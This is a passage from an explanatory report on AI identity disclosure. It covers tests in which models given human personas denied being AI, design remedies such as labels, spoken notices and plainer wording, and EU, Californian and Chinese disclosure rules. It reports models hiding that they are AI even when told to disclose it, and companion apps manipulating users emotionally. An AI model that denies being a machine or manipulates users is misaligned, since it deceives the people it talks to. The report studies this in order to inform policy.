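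A simple persona was enough to stop the model from saying that it was AI, which is alarming because companies routinely give their devices a name and a character. But the personas in this test were human, such as a 20-year-old man called Tom, and the longer descriptions told the model to answer surveys as an ordinary member of the public would. A model with those instructions has to contradict them to say that it is AI. An instruction to be "Jamie, the virtual assistant" doesn't create that conflict and might do less harm.

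The questions were also more formal than those most callers would ask. None of the 20 contained the words "robot", "recording" or "real person", and several were questions that hardly anyone would say aloud, such as "Is this dialogue with a human-like algorithm?" Each test was a single question in English, whereas a suspicious caller can ask again.

The exact rates may be out of date, because all six models have newer successors or competitors and the test came before OpenAI released GPT‑Live in July 2026. The weakness could last longer, because it comes from models following the instructions of the company that sets them up. When the researchers added the instruction "Always disclose you are AI when asked", models told to conceal that they were AI still disclosed it less than 25% of the time. The researchers recommend training models to disclose that they are AI, or adding a filter that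 recognises questions about identity and supplies the answer.

They would not require a device to disclose that it is a machine in response to every personal question. It must always answer "Are you human?" truthfully, but "Are you my girlfriend?" concerns a role that a companion character can play. They also require no disclosure when a user asks "What was your childhood like?" This protects people who are enjoying a story, but not those who ask because they believe the device had a childhood.

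### Remedies for people who never ask

Most people will not ask whether a caller is human if it hasn't occurred to them that it might be a machine. *Disclosure By Design* gives the example of fraudsters who clone a relative's voice and demand a ransom. A frightened parent doesn't stop to ask whether the voice is human, and the fraudster can choose a system that lies anyway. Answering truthfully when asked therefore helps only people who already have doubts. But if developers build it into the model, it works on any telephone line or app without the help of the company running the service.

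With a label on the screen, users don't have to ask whether they are talking to a machine. The label can also stay visible throughout a conversation, so users who join late or forget can still see it. But people learn to overlook labels, and companies have a reason to make them easy to overlook. When the researchers looked at Character.AI and Anthropic's Claude in January 2026, both displayed their notices in small type. Labels also don't work on telephone calls or on speakers without a screen.

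For those devices, a spoken notice is the only one of these remedies that lets an unsuspecting person know they are talking to a machine. It takes a few seconds, and the calls to truck drivers suggest that enough people notice even one sentence for it to change their behaviour. But someone who takes over the phone halfway through won't have heard it, and repeating it every few minutes would annoy everyone else. Without a notice, listeners can't rely on their ears, since they now do little better than guess with the best cloned voices.

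Another approach is to make the device sound less like a person all the time. *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling* (Miller, 2026) lists seven rules for an AI model that helps programmers. The rules ban the word "I", expressions of feeling, personal-sounding hedges and preferences, references to earlier conversation, chatty phrasing, and pleasantries. Under these rules, "Unfortunately, the test fails" becomes "The test fails."

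Miller ran 780 short conversations with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, half of them with the rules. With the rules, human-like expressions fell from 1,233 to 33, and the answers became 49% shorter. This shows that a company can remove most such wording with a page of instructions and no retraining. It provides little evidence about the effect on users, because the count covers much the same expressions that the rules prohibited, and Miller didn't test whether people reading the answers would check them more carefully. Miller also didn't test whether the shorter answers had lost useful explanations or warnings.

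The rule about hedges tells the model to write "unverified" where it would otherwise write "it seems". This preserves the warning if the model follows the rule well, but if the model just drops the hedge, the user loses one of the few human-like cues that could help them reject a wrong answer.

Plainer wording reaches people who never ask whether they are talking to a machine, but it doesn't tell them that they are. A caller who hears clipped sentences in a natural voice might think the speaker is a brusque employee. Plainer wording may also have little effect on people who know they are talking to a machine. Replacing "I" with "the system" made little consistent difference in Cohn and colleagues' experiment, and a warmer manner didn't change trust in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' trust game.

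Designers could instead show users something about how the machine works. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, showed people ten GPT-4 answers to the same question all at once, which no human adviser could do. They expected people to see the model as less human and to trust it more appropriately, but with only 19 participants they found no significant effect on either. Some participants took agreement among the answers as a sign of reliability, which is only partly reasonable because a model can repeat the same mistake ten times. One participant took differences among the answers as a sign of how much the model knew. The method would be hard to use in speech because users would have to listen to the ten answers one after another.

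### European law

Three places have rules, or draft rules, that bear directly on human-like devices. The table shows their main duties.

| Law | Who it covers | What users must learn, and when | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people | That they are dealing with an AI system, at the latest when the interaction starts | 2 August 2026 |
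| California's BOT Act | People who use bots online to mislead others for a sale or a vote | That it is a bot, clearly enough to prevent the deception | 1 July 2019 |
| California's Senate Bill 243, as enacted | Operators of companion chatbots | That the chatbot is artificial, if a reasonable person would think it human, with regular reminders for known minors | 1 January 2026 |
| China's draft measures on human-like interaction services | Providers of AI that imitates a personality and engages users emotionally | That they are dealing with AI, with further reminders during use | Draft of December 2025 |

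The European rule, part of the EU's AI Act, is the broadest. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list voice assistants, telephone hotlines, humanoid robots and companion pets among the systems it covers. The rule binds companies outside the EU that sell there, and it applied to existing products from the day it took effect. A company that breaks it faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the Act means.

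For speech, the Commission expects an explicit statement at the beginning, such as "This is an AI-powered assistant". A special tone alone isn't enough, and neither is the word "assistant", which could describe a person. A sentence in the company's terms and conditions isn't enough either. Disclosing late in a sales call, which preserved some of the chatbot's sales in Luo and colleagues' experiment, would break the rule.

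One notice will usually be enough, but the Commission thinks periodic reminders are likely to be necessary where people may be vulnerable, become attached, or suffer more from being misled, as with companions, health advice, financial advice and complaint handling. A system must also disclose that it is a machine when someone asks what it is, and when the conversation suggests that they are confused about this. This goes further than the scheme in *Disclosure By Design*. For example, a sincere question about a device's childhood is a fairly good sign that the user is confused.

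Under the guidelines, programs that act for someone else, as Duplex does, should disclose not only that they are artificial but also whom they are acting for. The opening of Duplex's calls in 2018 met the first requirement reasonably well, but as reported it named only Google and not the customer who wanted the table.

Providers don't have to tell people they are dealing with AI when that is obvious. The Commission limits this exception to cases where an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt, and it doesn't let providers use the exception for systems open to a general public that includes children or people with cognitive disabilities. The provider of a smart speaker must therefore give notice even to a family that knew what it was when they bought it, but no notice is needed for an oven that only takes cooking instructions.

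Here the law does take some account of manner, because under the guidelines a robotic voice makes it more obvious that a conversation is artificial, and a human-sounding voice makes it less obvious. A company may use either, but the more human the voice, the harder it is to avoid having to tell users that they are talking to a machine.

The rule doesn't cover some human-like conversations. A telephone menu that plays recordings of an actor in a fixed order isn't an AI system under the Act. A call-centre worker who reads out an AI's suggestions is also exempt, because the customer is dealing with a person. The customer may unknowingly rely on a language model's answer, and may trust it more because they hear it in a human voice.

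Article 50 separately requires companies that use emotion recognition systems to tell the people exposed to them. This matters for devices that adapt to an angry caller or a sad driver. The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, with narrow exceptions.

The Commission says disclosure is meant to let people make informed decisions, adjust their trust and avoid over-reliance. Disclosure should work well against the mistake the receptionists made in 2018. The evidence that it prevents over-reliance is much weaker. The people who believed a chatty assistant's false health claims, and those who agreed more often with a warm chatbot's wrong answers, knew they were dealing with AI.

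### California and China

California's BOT Act, the older of the state's two laws, prohibits using a bot to mislead people online about its artificial identity only when the aim is to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. Disclosing that the bot is artificial is a defence. The Act is narrower than the general requirement for AI systems to identify themselves that *Disclosure By Design* describes. It seems not to cover an ordinary telephone sales call like those in Luo and colleagues' experiment, because it defines "online" by reference to websites and apps. It also seems not to cover a chatbot that hides what it is for another reason, such as to keep a lonely person talking.

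Senate Bill 243 covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. When the operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind the user at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. The law also goes beyond disclosure by requiring operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

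The bill exempts customer-service bots. It also exempts smart speakers, but only if they don't sustain a relationship across conversations and aren't likely to produce emotional responses in the user. A software update that gave a speaker a memory and a more affectionate manner could therefore end its exemption. This limit is sensible, since the bill is meant to address affection and attachment, but "likely to elicit emotional responses" is vague and could also cover frustration with a speaker that keeps mishearing the user.

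China's internet regulator went furthest in regulating the human-like manner itself. Draft rules it published for comment in December 2025 would require providers to tell users clearly that they are dealing with AI, remind them again when they show signs of dependence, and suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. The rules would also forbid providers from manipulating users emotionally, making addiction or the replacement of human company a design goal, or offering elderly users an imitation of their own relatives.

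These rules address harms that a notice does not prevent. For example, a subscriber who pays for another month because an app says it will be lonely if they leave already knows that the app is a machine. The EU's AI Act covers some such cases under a separate ban on manipulative techniques, but only where the techniques distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

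Rules about manner are harder to enforce than rules about disclosure. An inspector can phone a company and hear within seconds whether the voice says it is AI. To show that the company designed the voice to make people dependent, the inspector would need the company's internal documents or a longer version of Fang and colleagues' randomised trial.
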